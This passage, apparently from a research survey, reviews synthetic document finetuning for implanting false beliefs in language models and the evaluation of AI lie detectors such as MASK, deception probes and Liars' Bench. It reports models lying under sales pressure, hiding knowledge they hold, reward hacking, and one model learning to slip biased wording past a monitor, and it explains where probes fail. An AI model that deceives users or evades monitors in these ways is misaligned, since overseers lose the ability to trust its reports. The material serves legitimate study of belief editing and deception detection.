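In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), training determines which weights change. The researcher writes several paragraphs describing a world in which the chosen claim is true. This description settles some questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. A language model then proposes document types (textbooks, news articles, academic papers) and specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them.

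For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents were about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens supporting each claim. Each document began with a short marker that the model received as input but was not trained to produce. Without the marker and the web pages, models tended to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

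They did this for 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example | What the training text contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports that contradict it |
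| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US never put its April 2025 tariff plan into effect | Nothing on the event |

(A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.)

One of the nine egregious claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). The claim came with other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla.

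Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and local editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 sets of standing instructions meant to convince the model of the claim, and kept the most effective set. For local editing, they split the description into single-sentence facts and inserted those with AlphaEdit. They then measured *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training.

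### Following the cake claim

The first tests measured generality, which is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. It also had to answer questions about the claim's consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and make rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. That budget depends on how hot the ovens run, because heat affects how fast they wear out.

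Prompted and SDF models usually answered as if the implanted claim were true, though less reliably when the claim was egregious and they had a practical task. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Another implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and SDF models recommended it and cited the invented research, while the AlphaEdit model weighed both sides without mentioning the research. Inserting many more versions of each fact did not make AlphaEdit work better.

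The percentages behind these results require careful interpretation because another model judged the answers and Slocum and colleagues excluded the ambiguous ones. If 30 of 100 budget estimates rely on 450°F, 10 rely on 350°F and 60 rely on neither, the model scores 75%, even though the claim made no visible difference to most of its answers.

When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents, 40,000, from fewer prompts, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on generality. Training on thousands of paraphrases of one description teaches a model to repeat a claim, but learning to use it takes examples from varied contexts, such as recipes, oven manuals and business plans. The claims also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

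The size of the change to the weights seems to matter less. SDF normally trains a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's own. After ten passes through the documents, SDF still implanted beliefs well with adapters of rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit. But adapters usually change matrices throughout the model, whereas ROME changes one, so this doesn't prove that changing a single matrix would be enough.

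### Challenging the implanted belief

Models given a false claim through prompting and through SDF behaved similarly until someone challenged the claim. Slocum and colleagues told models that recent training had taught them something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked models what was wrong with a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

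The egregious claims were the main exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models also did badly on egregious claims when they had to choose between full descriptions of the true and the false world.

Longer reasoning did not help the models find the truth. In a test on six claims, including the one about cakes, Qwen3 32B was told to look for contradictions and reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one example, it recalled that recipes commonly recommend 350°F, considered both temperatures, and settled on 450°F. Across the six claims, models changed sides during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This could mean that the beliefs are deep, but Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training has not taught models to question their beliefs when they reason.

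To test whether SDF models were only playing along, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also abandoned the claim more often than SDF models did when a wrong answer would cause real harm, at least for subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to play a role, though the evidence is again weakest for the egregious claims.

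An authoritative source had more effect than argument. When a model working as an agent ran a web search and found a full account of the true facts, it gave up its SDF beliefs much more often. But search results supporting the false account swayed the unmodified model about as much for most kinds of claim. So on this test, beliefs from ordinary training were no more secure than those implanted by SDF. Some of this change is reasonable, since a person might also trust a detailed reference work over their own memory.

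The models acquired these beliefs in a much less reasonable way. In one experiment, every training document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, models recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, yet training on them implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the warning. A person who read 40,000 articles with that warning at the top would not believe them. The implanted claims behave like beliefs in most tests, but the models did not reach them by weighing evidence.

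### Why the probes disagreed

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the implanted claims in the models' activations. They first trained a truth probe on general knowledge, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then ran the probe on two answers to a question about the implanted claim, and counted a success when it classified the false answer (450°F for cakes) as true and the true answer (350°F) as false. Most claims implanted by SDF passed this test, though some of the egregious ones again failed.

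Prompted claims also passed, although prompted models abandoned them when challenged, so passing an ordinary probe is not enough to show that a model has a lasting belief. The probe seems to track what the model treats as true in the current context, which a persuasive prompt can change for the length of a chat, as the conversation about chakras did for Gemma.

An ordinary probe's training data also contains no implanted claims, so the probe cannot learn what might distinguish them. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They then trained adversarial probes on 59 of the 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested each probe on the remaining topic. Such a probe can use any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from everything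 else the model treats as true.

These probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. So for the most plausible claims, a linear probe could find no difference in the activations that generalized to a new topic.

The probes may have caught claims that the model believes, because its activations may carry a trace of where a claim came from. People can often tell something they learned last week from something they have known since childhood, without doubting either. Slocum and colleagues included true claims implanted in the same way so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting synthetic documents. When they left out these true claims, the probes caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff, which suggests that SDF leaves such a trace.

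The documents themselves may leave another trace. They used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, presumably because their writers presented the false claims as remarkable discoveries. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe responded partly to how normal or conventional something was. It also responded to signs of falsehood and of hypothetical scenarios, which fits better with the model disbelieving the claims.

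To show that the model disbelieves a claim, researchers would have to find that it uses the difference, for example by relying less on claims the probe flags. The gravity model, which could recognise its own law as false, looks more like a case of disbelief. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a capable model that knew about SDF might use such traces to infer that a claim was planted.

### Effects on unrelated beliefs

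If beliefs depend on one another, implanting one should change related beliefs sensibly and leave the rest alone. SDF sometimes changes unrelated beliefs too. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to "real" and "fictional" after prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Tavoxidine is an invented name that appeared in none of the training documents.

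Nutter and colleagues first tested models trained with SDF to have unusual habits, such as steering answers towards animal welfare. Before this training, Qwen3 14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 3%. Afterwards, the figures averaged 55% and 53%. They call this loss of the boundary between real and invented things "reality drift".

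They suspected that the damage came from training on a finished chat model, which disturbs what post-training had taught it. Their alternative, grafting, applies SDF to the base model and then adds the resulting change to the chat model:

new weights = chat weights + (base weights after SDF − base weights before SDF).

The table shows the effects of implanting five false claims in Qwen3 14B. The gap is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1|, as a percentage, where P is the probability that the model prefers one item of a pair to the other. For example, a model that prefers one item 90% of the time scores 80 on that pair, while a 55% preference scores 10.

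| Model | Belief in the false claims (%) | Gap between real and made-up things | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the chat model | 92.8 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting implants the claims slightly less strongly than full training does, and a weaker belief might do less damage. The row for training stopped earlier therefore compares the two methods at about equal belief strength. The grafted model still kept far more of its preferences and its sense of what is real.

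Adding a marker to each document also removed much of the reality drift, but it weakened the trained habits. Slocum and colleagues used such a marker, so their models may have drifted less than the worst cases here.

Reality drift is somewhat reasonable given that the documents treat invented companies and people as real. But believing that cakes bake at 450°F is no reason to become less sure that Harry Potter is fictional. Changing one belief in a model can therefore change others that are logically unrelated to it. An overseer who checks only the implanted claim and its consequences could miss these side effects.

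### A belief that lasts only as long as the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special field of its instructions. They trained it on thousands of false claims, each placed in the field on its own and followed by documents that took the claim for granted. They then tested the model on new claims.

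An answer counted as showing belief if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3 8B gave such answers 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough calculations, the trained model came close to models trained with SDF on the specific claim, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It did worse when a user pushed back.

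The 9% understates how often the original model went along with a claim, because it usually did so while naming the prompt as its source. Naming the prompt is accurate, and a person relying on a briefing note might do the same. The measure therefore combines whether the model acts on the claim with whether it presents the claim as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model directly for not mentioning the prompt, and they acknowledge that this could teach the model to hide the source without believing the claim any more firmly.

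A test for hidden doubt used a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into the words they make more likely. When the original model read a false claim in the prompt, the lens often produced words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the trained model, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims. This is encouraging, though a model could represent doubt in a form that the lens doesn't translate into those words.

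Even if the belief is real, it depends on the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger chose training settings so that the model would not believe a claim once it was no longer in the instructions. Within a chat, the belief can hold across many tasks, but another instance of the same model won't share it. The belief is limited to the conversation, like the estimates that models reach by reasoning, whereas SDF changes what every instance starts with.

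### From implanted facts to behaviour and later learning

A model may use an implanted fact in its answers without changing how it behaves more generally. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares two kinds of training. In one, models learned from conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still appeared in a separate task that measured gender bias. In the other, models learned from synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Their attitudes changed only on directly related questions, and their behaviour on other tasks did not change.

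This seems to conflict with the smart oven result, but the tasks differ. A recipe needs a temperature, so a model that believes 450°F is correct only has to fill it in. A fact about factory farming changes a decision only if the model also cares about animals and sees that the decision affects them. Beliefs guide action together with desires, and the conversations may have trained something closer to desires. The two kinds of training also differed in subject and format, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

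*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief would shape what a model learned later. It studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by writing code that exits before the tests can run. Learning to cheat can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also deceives users or helps people with harmful aims. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this broader misbehavior, perhaps because the model no longer learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

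Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. By the usual tests of belief depth, the training worked. The model approved of reward hacking when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged, and it rated its own cheating more favourably. Jose and Stastny then rewarded the model for cheating on coding problems.

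The model that had read the documents became more misaligned than models that had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. An instruction during training did prevent misalignment from spreading in the same setting. So the model expressed the implanted belief consistently, but the belief did not determine how it generalised from its own cheating.

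A further experiment suggests a reason. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents in which systems that cheat also tend to judge whether actions are right by their consequences. When that model learned to cheat, it did become more likely to reason this way. SDF had created a new link, but had not removed the one between cheating and misbehaviour that the model had learned in pretraining. Beliefs about plain facts, such as baking temperatures, might also survive later training better than the belief that cheating is acceptable, which is a value judgement. The study covers only one model and one set of coding problems.

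### Whether there is a belief to edit

These findings give some support to the objection that language models have many belief-like tendencies but no definite beliefs for an editor to change. An edit may change a model's statements about a claim without changing its reasoning, or change both without changing its later learning. The gravity model relied on the inverse cube law in one kind of question and rejected it in another, so neither saying that it believes the law nor saying that it doesn't would predict its answers to both.

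Researchers who implant a claim through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) still have to check whether the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is much the same as checking for a belief in any other model, and that role play and sensitivity to context complicate both. A claim's stability depends more on what it is about than on whether it came from SDF.

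But separate tendencies would not explain the successful cases. For plausible claims, one training run changed the model's direct answers, its work on practical tasks, its rough calculations and its answers in four other languages, and most of these changes held up under determined challenge. Since the documents did not train the model separately for each test, the simpler explanation is that they changed something all these answers draw on, as the working definition of a belief requires.

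The failures also look predictable. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to false answers in multiple-choice questions before SDF training predicted fairly well how deeply SDF would implant each claim (r² near 0.6 on most tests). The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor. We would expect these results if the model already held graded beliefs that new training had to overcome, and if it could not report them accurately.

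The objection is therefore more convincing for some claims than for others. When the model knows little that contradicts a claim, SDF can produce a state stable enough to count as a belief by most of the tests anyone has tried. When a claim conflicts with much of what the model knows, the new belief can coexist with the old one instead of replacing it, and which one the model uses then depends on the question.

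## Detecting lies when the model's belief is the standard

The Llama model that used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems also called the law false when asked to criticise it. Whether either answer was a lie depends on what the model believed when it gave it, which can't be settled by checking the physics. A false statement about gravity is an error rather than a lie if the model has no belief about gravity, and a true statement can be a lie if the model believes the opposite. Lie detection depends on belief more directly than any other oversight method, because an overseer has to know what the model believes before counting anything as a lie.

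### How the MASK benchmark labels a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares models' statements with their beliefs in 1,500 test cases. Each case has a proposition with a blank to fill, the correct answer, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. Most cases also have neutral questions about the same proposition.

As an invented example, suppose the proposition is "Antibiotics do / do not kill the flu virus". The correct answer is "do not". To find out what the model believes, the testers ask about the proposition three times in a neutral chat whose only standing instruction is to be a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no propositions like this one, they add two indirect questions, such as whether a doctor should prescribe penicillin for an ordinary case of flu. If all the answers agree that antibiotics don't kill the virus, the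 testers record that as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, or the model answers that it doesn't know, they record "no belief".

In a separate chat, the pressure prompt makes the model the sales assistant of an online pharmacy with too many antibiotics in stock. A customer asks whether they will cure her flu, and the model says yes. Another language model translates this reply and the earlier answers into "do" or "do not", and a program compares the two. They differ, so the reply counts as a lie. "Some people find that they help" would count as evasion. If the model had believed that antibiotics kill the virus, the same sales pitch would count as honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

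Ten of the best-known models of early 2025 lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Ren and colleagues define a model's honesty score as the share of cases in which it doesn't lie, so cases where it has no consistent belief raise the score. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of cases, which gives it an honesty score of 86.9%, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. In most of the rest, it evaded the question or had no belief to contradict. Suppose a model lies in 15 of 100 cases and has no consistent belief in 40. Its honesty score is 85%, but it lies in 25% of the 60 cases where it has a belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a consistent belief, the link between computing power and lying became weaker but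 didn't disappear.

Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that beliefs are valid to study in language models. However, the checks all take place in neutral chats, so they show that a belief survives rewording but not that it survives the pressure prompt, as it must for the response to be a lie. One of the benchmark's six categories has no consistency check. In that category, the standing instructions supply the facts, such as a security breach that the model is supposed to hide, and Ren and colleagues assume that the model believes them.

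### Deception probes on wider tests

Asking about a proposition in a second, neutral chat works for facts about flu, but not for what an agent did an hour ago or plans to do next. A probe might instead detect a lie from the activations that accompany it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known probe of this kind in 2025, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how it works. The training data pairs factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the resulting activations apart. To test a reply, researchers average the probe's score over its tokens and flag the reply if the average exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 1% of replies to ordinary, harmless requests would be flagged.

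Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

Even if the probe flags only 1% of honest replies, most of its alarms will be false when lies are rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies and 100 of them are lies. The probe would catch about 73 lies and wrongly flag about 999 honest replies, so only about one alarm in fifteen would be a real lie.

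Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models in seven settings. The benchmark treats what a model consistently asserts without pressure as its belief. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of the settings. In two of them, a user who has announced a harmful aim asks a question, and the model either denies knowing the answer or gives a different answer from its usual one. In the third, the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than guessing in most of the settings.

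The denials were the hardest to detect. For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a deeper layer and got 0.94. Their probe ranked the lies above most of the honest replies, but all 139 lies scored below the usual threshold, so it flagged none of them.

The 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the lies in this setting are denials of knowledge, and few of the honest replies are, so checking only whether a reply denies knowing the answer would score 0.92 without using any activations.

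For a fairer test, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." The model knew the answer only when it lied. To detect whether the model knew the answer, they collected 60 questions that it could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

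The resulting direction scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral. The upper end of the range for random directions was 0.73 on Llama and 0.76 on Mistral. The direction barely beat random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, although the Gemma test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the subject of the question. This is probably the most direct attempt to read whether a model knows something it denies knowing, and it works modestly on some models.

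Other results from 2026 are also mixed. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each setting. None of the detectors caught half the lies on any model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that detection depends on whether a lie fabricates, exaggerates or omits something, but that no kind is always the easiest to detect. In a lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest, the leading entries used active methods, such as having the suspected model judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues' main detector would have come 16th of 30 on the eight datasets they could test.

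### When a contradiction is not a lie

These failures could mean that the detectors are poor, or that many of the "lies" are not lies. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. A clear case would be a model that behaves well in safety tests so that its developer will release it. Labelling a reply as strategic deception therefore requires a claim about the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

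A reply that looks deceptive may be a conditioned reflex rather than an attempt to mislead. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If the owner becomes openly sceptical and the dog carries on as before, habit is the better explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has a similar habit, rather than a plan to influence what Alice believes.

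Some cases are harder to classify. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model wrote summaries of loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It could have worked out how to fool the monitor, or it could have picked up a harsher tone for some nationalities without representing the monitor. Researchers would need further experiments to tell these explanations apart, varying what the model is told and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

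Role play causes a different problem. One MASK case casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene that shows the agent snapping to attention and describes his posture and expression. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but novelists also write false sentences without lying.

To test whether models treat such scenarios as realistic, Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the standing instructions from MASK, along with instructions from real customers as a control, and asked whether they would be likely to encounter them in real use. Every model except Gemma 3 27B rated most categories of MASK much less plausible than the control. Because the question itself might have biased their answers, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever wrote each prompt. It often guessed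 an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

After a MASK conversation, they then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini almost always dropped the character and identified itself as Gemini.

Ren and colleagues had run a similar check on GPT-4o and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed its replies with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie, and its account of whether it had lied matched their labels 83.6% of the time. They took this to confirm that the benchmark measures lying. Smith and colleagues think a model that readily steps out of a scenario may never have been trying to deceive anyone. The findings are compatible, since both suggest that the model keeps its ordinary beliefs during the scenario. The two groups disagree about whether it intended to deceive. MASK's definition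 of lying includes that intention, but Ren and colleagues build it into the scenarios and don't check for it separately.

The third problem bears most directly on whether beliefs are stable, because a prompt may change the belief the model is supposed to be contradicting. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When told to stop role-playing, it mostly went on identifying itself as Qwen. To get a different answer, they had to question it at length with convincing evidence, or use contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards.

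Obedience to the standing instructions doesn't explain this well. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", or named an obviously fictional character, Gemini returned to its own identity on request. The researchers also couldn't easily persuade Gemini to identify as Qwen when it had no standing instructions. Models also rated the Qwen instructions as far more plausible than the MASK ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen instructions probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

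It is fairly reasonable for a model to believe such instructions, because it has little other evidence about which product it is running in and the developer is usually right about it. The instructions are much weaker evidence against a fact that thousands of training texts support. So this problem is probably worse for a model's identity, its situation and recent events than for whether antibiotics kill viruses. Unfortunately, an overseer most wants a lie detector for the first group of topics, for example to check whether the model thinks it is being tested. Training can also extend the problem to ordinary facts. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe claims in its prompt sometimes dismissed the true account as outdated.

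### One sales pitch, four labels

In the pharmacy case, the model consistently said in neutral chats that antibiotics don't kill the flu virus, then told a customer they would cure her flu. MASK would label this a lie. The table shows how the label changes with the explanation.

| Explanation | What the model believes as it replies | Evidence for it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The drug won't work, but the customer will buy it if she thinks it will | The model changes its story when the customer says she is a doctor | Lie and strategic deception |
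| Reflex | Possibly nothing about flu | The model tells the doctor the same thing, and praises any product in the same way | Not strategic, and a lie only if the model registers that the claim is false |
| Role play | The drug won't work, and there is no real customer | The model corrects itself when told to stop role-playing, and calls the scenario a test | Fiction |
| Changed belief | The drug works | The model relies on the claim for other tasks in the same chat, such as planning a hospital's flu supplies | Honest error |

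Ren and colleagues tried to exclude the last two explanations by leaving out obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that contain purported new evidence. For example, they would leave out a prompt with news of a new antibiotic that also attacks viruses. The plausibility tests suggest that they were less successful at excluding role play.

The evidence in the table is not conclusive either. If the model repeats its claim after being told to stop role-playing, it may have changed its belief, or it may still be lying. Interrogation is least reliable when the model keeps up a lie, and the overseer then has to infer its belief from what it does in other contexts, which assumes that the belief is stable.

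MASK can also miss deception because it checks only one proposition per case. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a model working for a church admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building. It then invented reassuring details, including a pest control company. MASK counted the reply as honest because it checked only whether the staff knew about the rodents.

### Five workarounds

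Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. One is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, as Liars' Bench does. Such statements are easier to produce, and a detector for them would also catch strategic lies that use them. But researchers would still have to know what the model believes in the context where it makes the statement. A model can say something false by reflex, without drawing on a belief, a prompt can change what it believes, and it isn't clear whether a line of fiction counts as false.

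Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it is trying to deceive. However, every example labelled deceptive would then contain an open statement of intent, and any deception without one would be labelled honest. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising talk of deception, and that score wouldn't show whether it could catch a model that deceives without stating its intent. Current models mostly need to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated deception, but future ones may do more of that reasoning internally or learn to disguise what they write.

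A third approach is to train a model to have a known belief and to lie about it. Researchers still have to check that the model has the belief, as they do after implanting a claim with synthetic documents. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked their beliefs more carefully. Some were trained to believe that the user is a woman (or a man) and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine "allée". When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. On tasks unlike those in training, the version built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the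 intended gender 60% of the time, and the version built on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time.

Detectors did badly on these better-verified lies. Their scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's probe fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on lies the model was trained to tell. A classifier that uses a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

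Goldowsky-Dill's probe also failed when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so training wasn't the only cause. That probe seems unsuited to this kind of lie. The new probe did well on the prompted version (0.85), which suggests that training did make the lie harder for the new probe to detect.

Another language model that read the tested model's reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that showed up in the reasoning, which they acknowledge is circular. Researchers can't prove that a test case is a lie unless they can already detect the belief behind it, so the test can't include lies that no method detects.

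Researchers could instead study deception that no one set up, for example in agents that cheat on programming tasks. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence of its beliefs than two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues find this approach promising, but each case has more possible explanations than a staged one. Many of these cases may be reflexes that training happened to reward, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

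Finally, developers could train detectors on simple lies and hope that the detectors also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether this has worked without some well-labelled cases of strategic deception, though they don't claim that it will fail. A developer would want such a check before stopping a release because of a detector's reading, especially if nothing in the model's behaviour looked wrong.

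### How much imperfect labels matter

A lie detector can be more accurate than its benchmark score if some of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers in the part of Liars' Bench where a model gives a harmful user an answer other than its usual one. The checking model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If a third of the cases labelled as lies were not lies, a perfect detector would flag only two thirds of them and look mediocre.

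Systematic mistakes do more damage, because a detector can learn them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered factual questions either as the usual assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A false answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says, whatever the character would believe. Von Klinski and colleagues justify this definition on the grounds that users see the same falsehood either way. It removes the ambiguity about role play, but it would also count Gemini as lying when it says that it is Qwen.

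On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But a probe could have done this just by detecting which prompt preceded each answer. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, Goldowsky-Dill's probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and the "did you lie?" probe from 0.90 to 0.33.

One likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. In another test, the model was told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. On questions like this, all but one of the existing probes did worse than chance.

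The researchers then trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, their negations, and questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. The probe scored about 0.98 on Llama, whether or not the two kinds of answer shared a prompt, and at least 0.90 on both Gemma models. This result is good evidence for the reply to Smith and colleagues, since the training data included no flat-earthers or strategic deception. It also suggests that the assistant's beliefs about settled facts are still present in the activations while the model plays someone else.

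The Gemma models included Gemma 3 27B, whose truth readings reversed after the long conversation about chakras. A probe like this one might have kept separating true claims from false ones in that conversation too, but von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a similar result. A Llama model trained to play historical figures defended their false beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged.

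Lies may also be easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on prompted lies across 31 models, and all four worked better as the models' general ability rose, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This fits the findings that larger models do better on MASK's consistency checks and that a single degree of belief predicts most of a strong model's choices. So models often seem to hold stable beliefs about well-known facts, which a lie would contradict. There is much less evidence for beliefs that a model has been trained to hide.

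How good a detector has to be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, it doesn't matter much if a detector responds to misbehaviour in general, since an investigator can follow up each alarm. Fulfilling the strong hope could mean showing that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Cooney and colleagues consider this far out of reach for current methods.

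Smith and colleagues suggest one test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player then wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is providing useful information. But that information might not be about lies. In Werewolf, a detector could help a player win by identifying who has the werewolf role, so it would also have to work in games where the liars have no fixed role.

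## What other oversight and correction methods assume about beliefs

A lie detector checks something a model has said, but an overseer may need to know something the model hasn't mentioned. Other methods try to draw that information out, train the model to be more honest, or change what it knows. They differ in which of the four demands they make: that a belief exists, is stable across contexts, is readable and drives behaviour.

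### Drawing out what a model doesn't report

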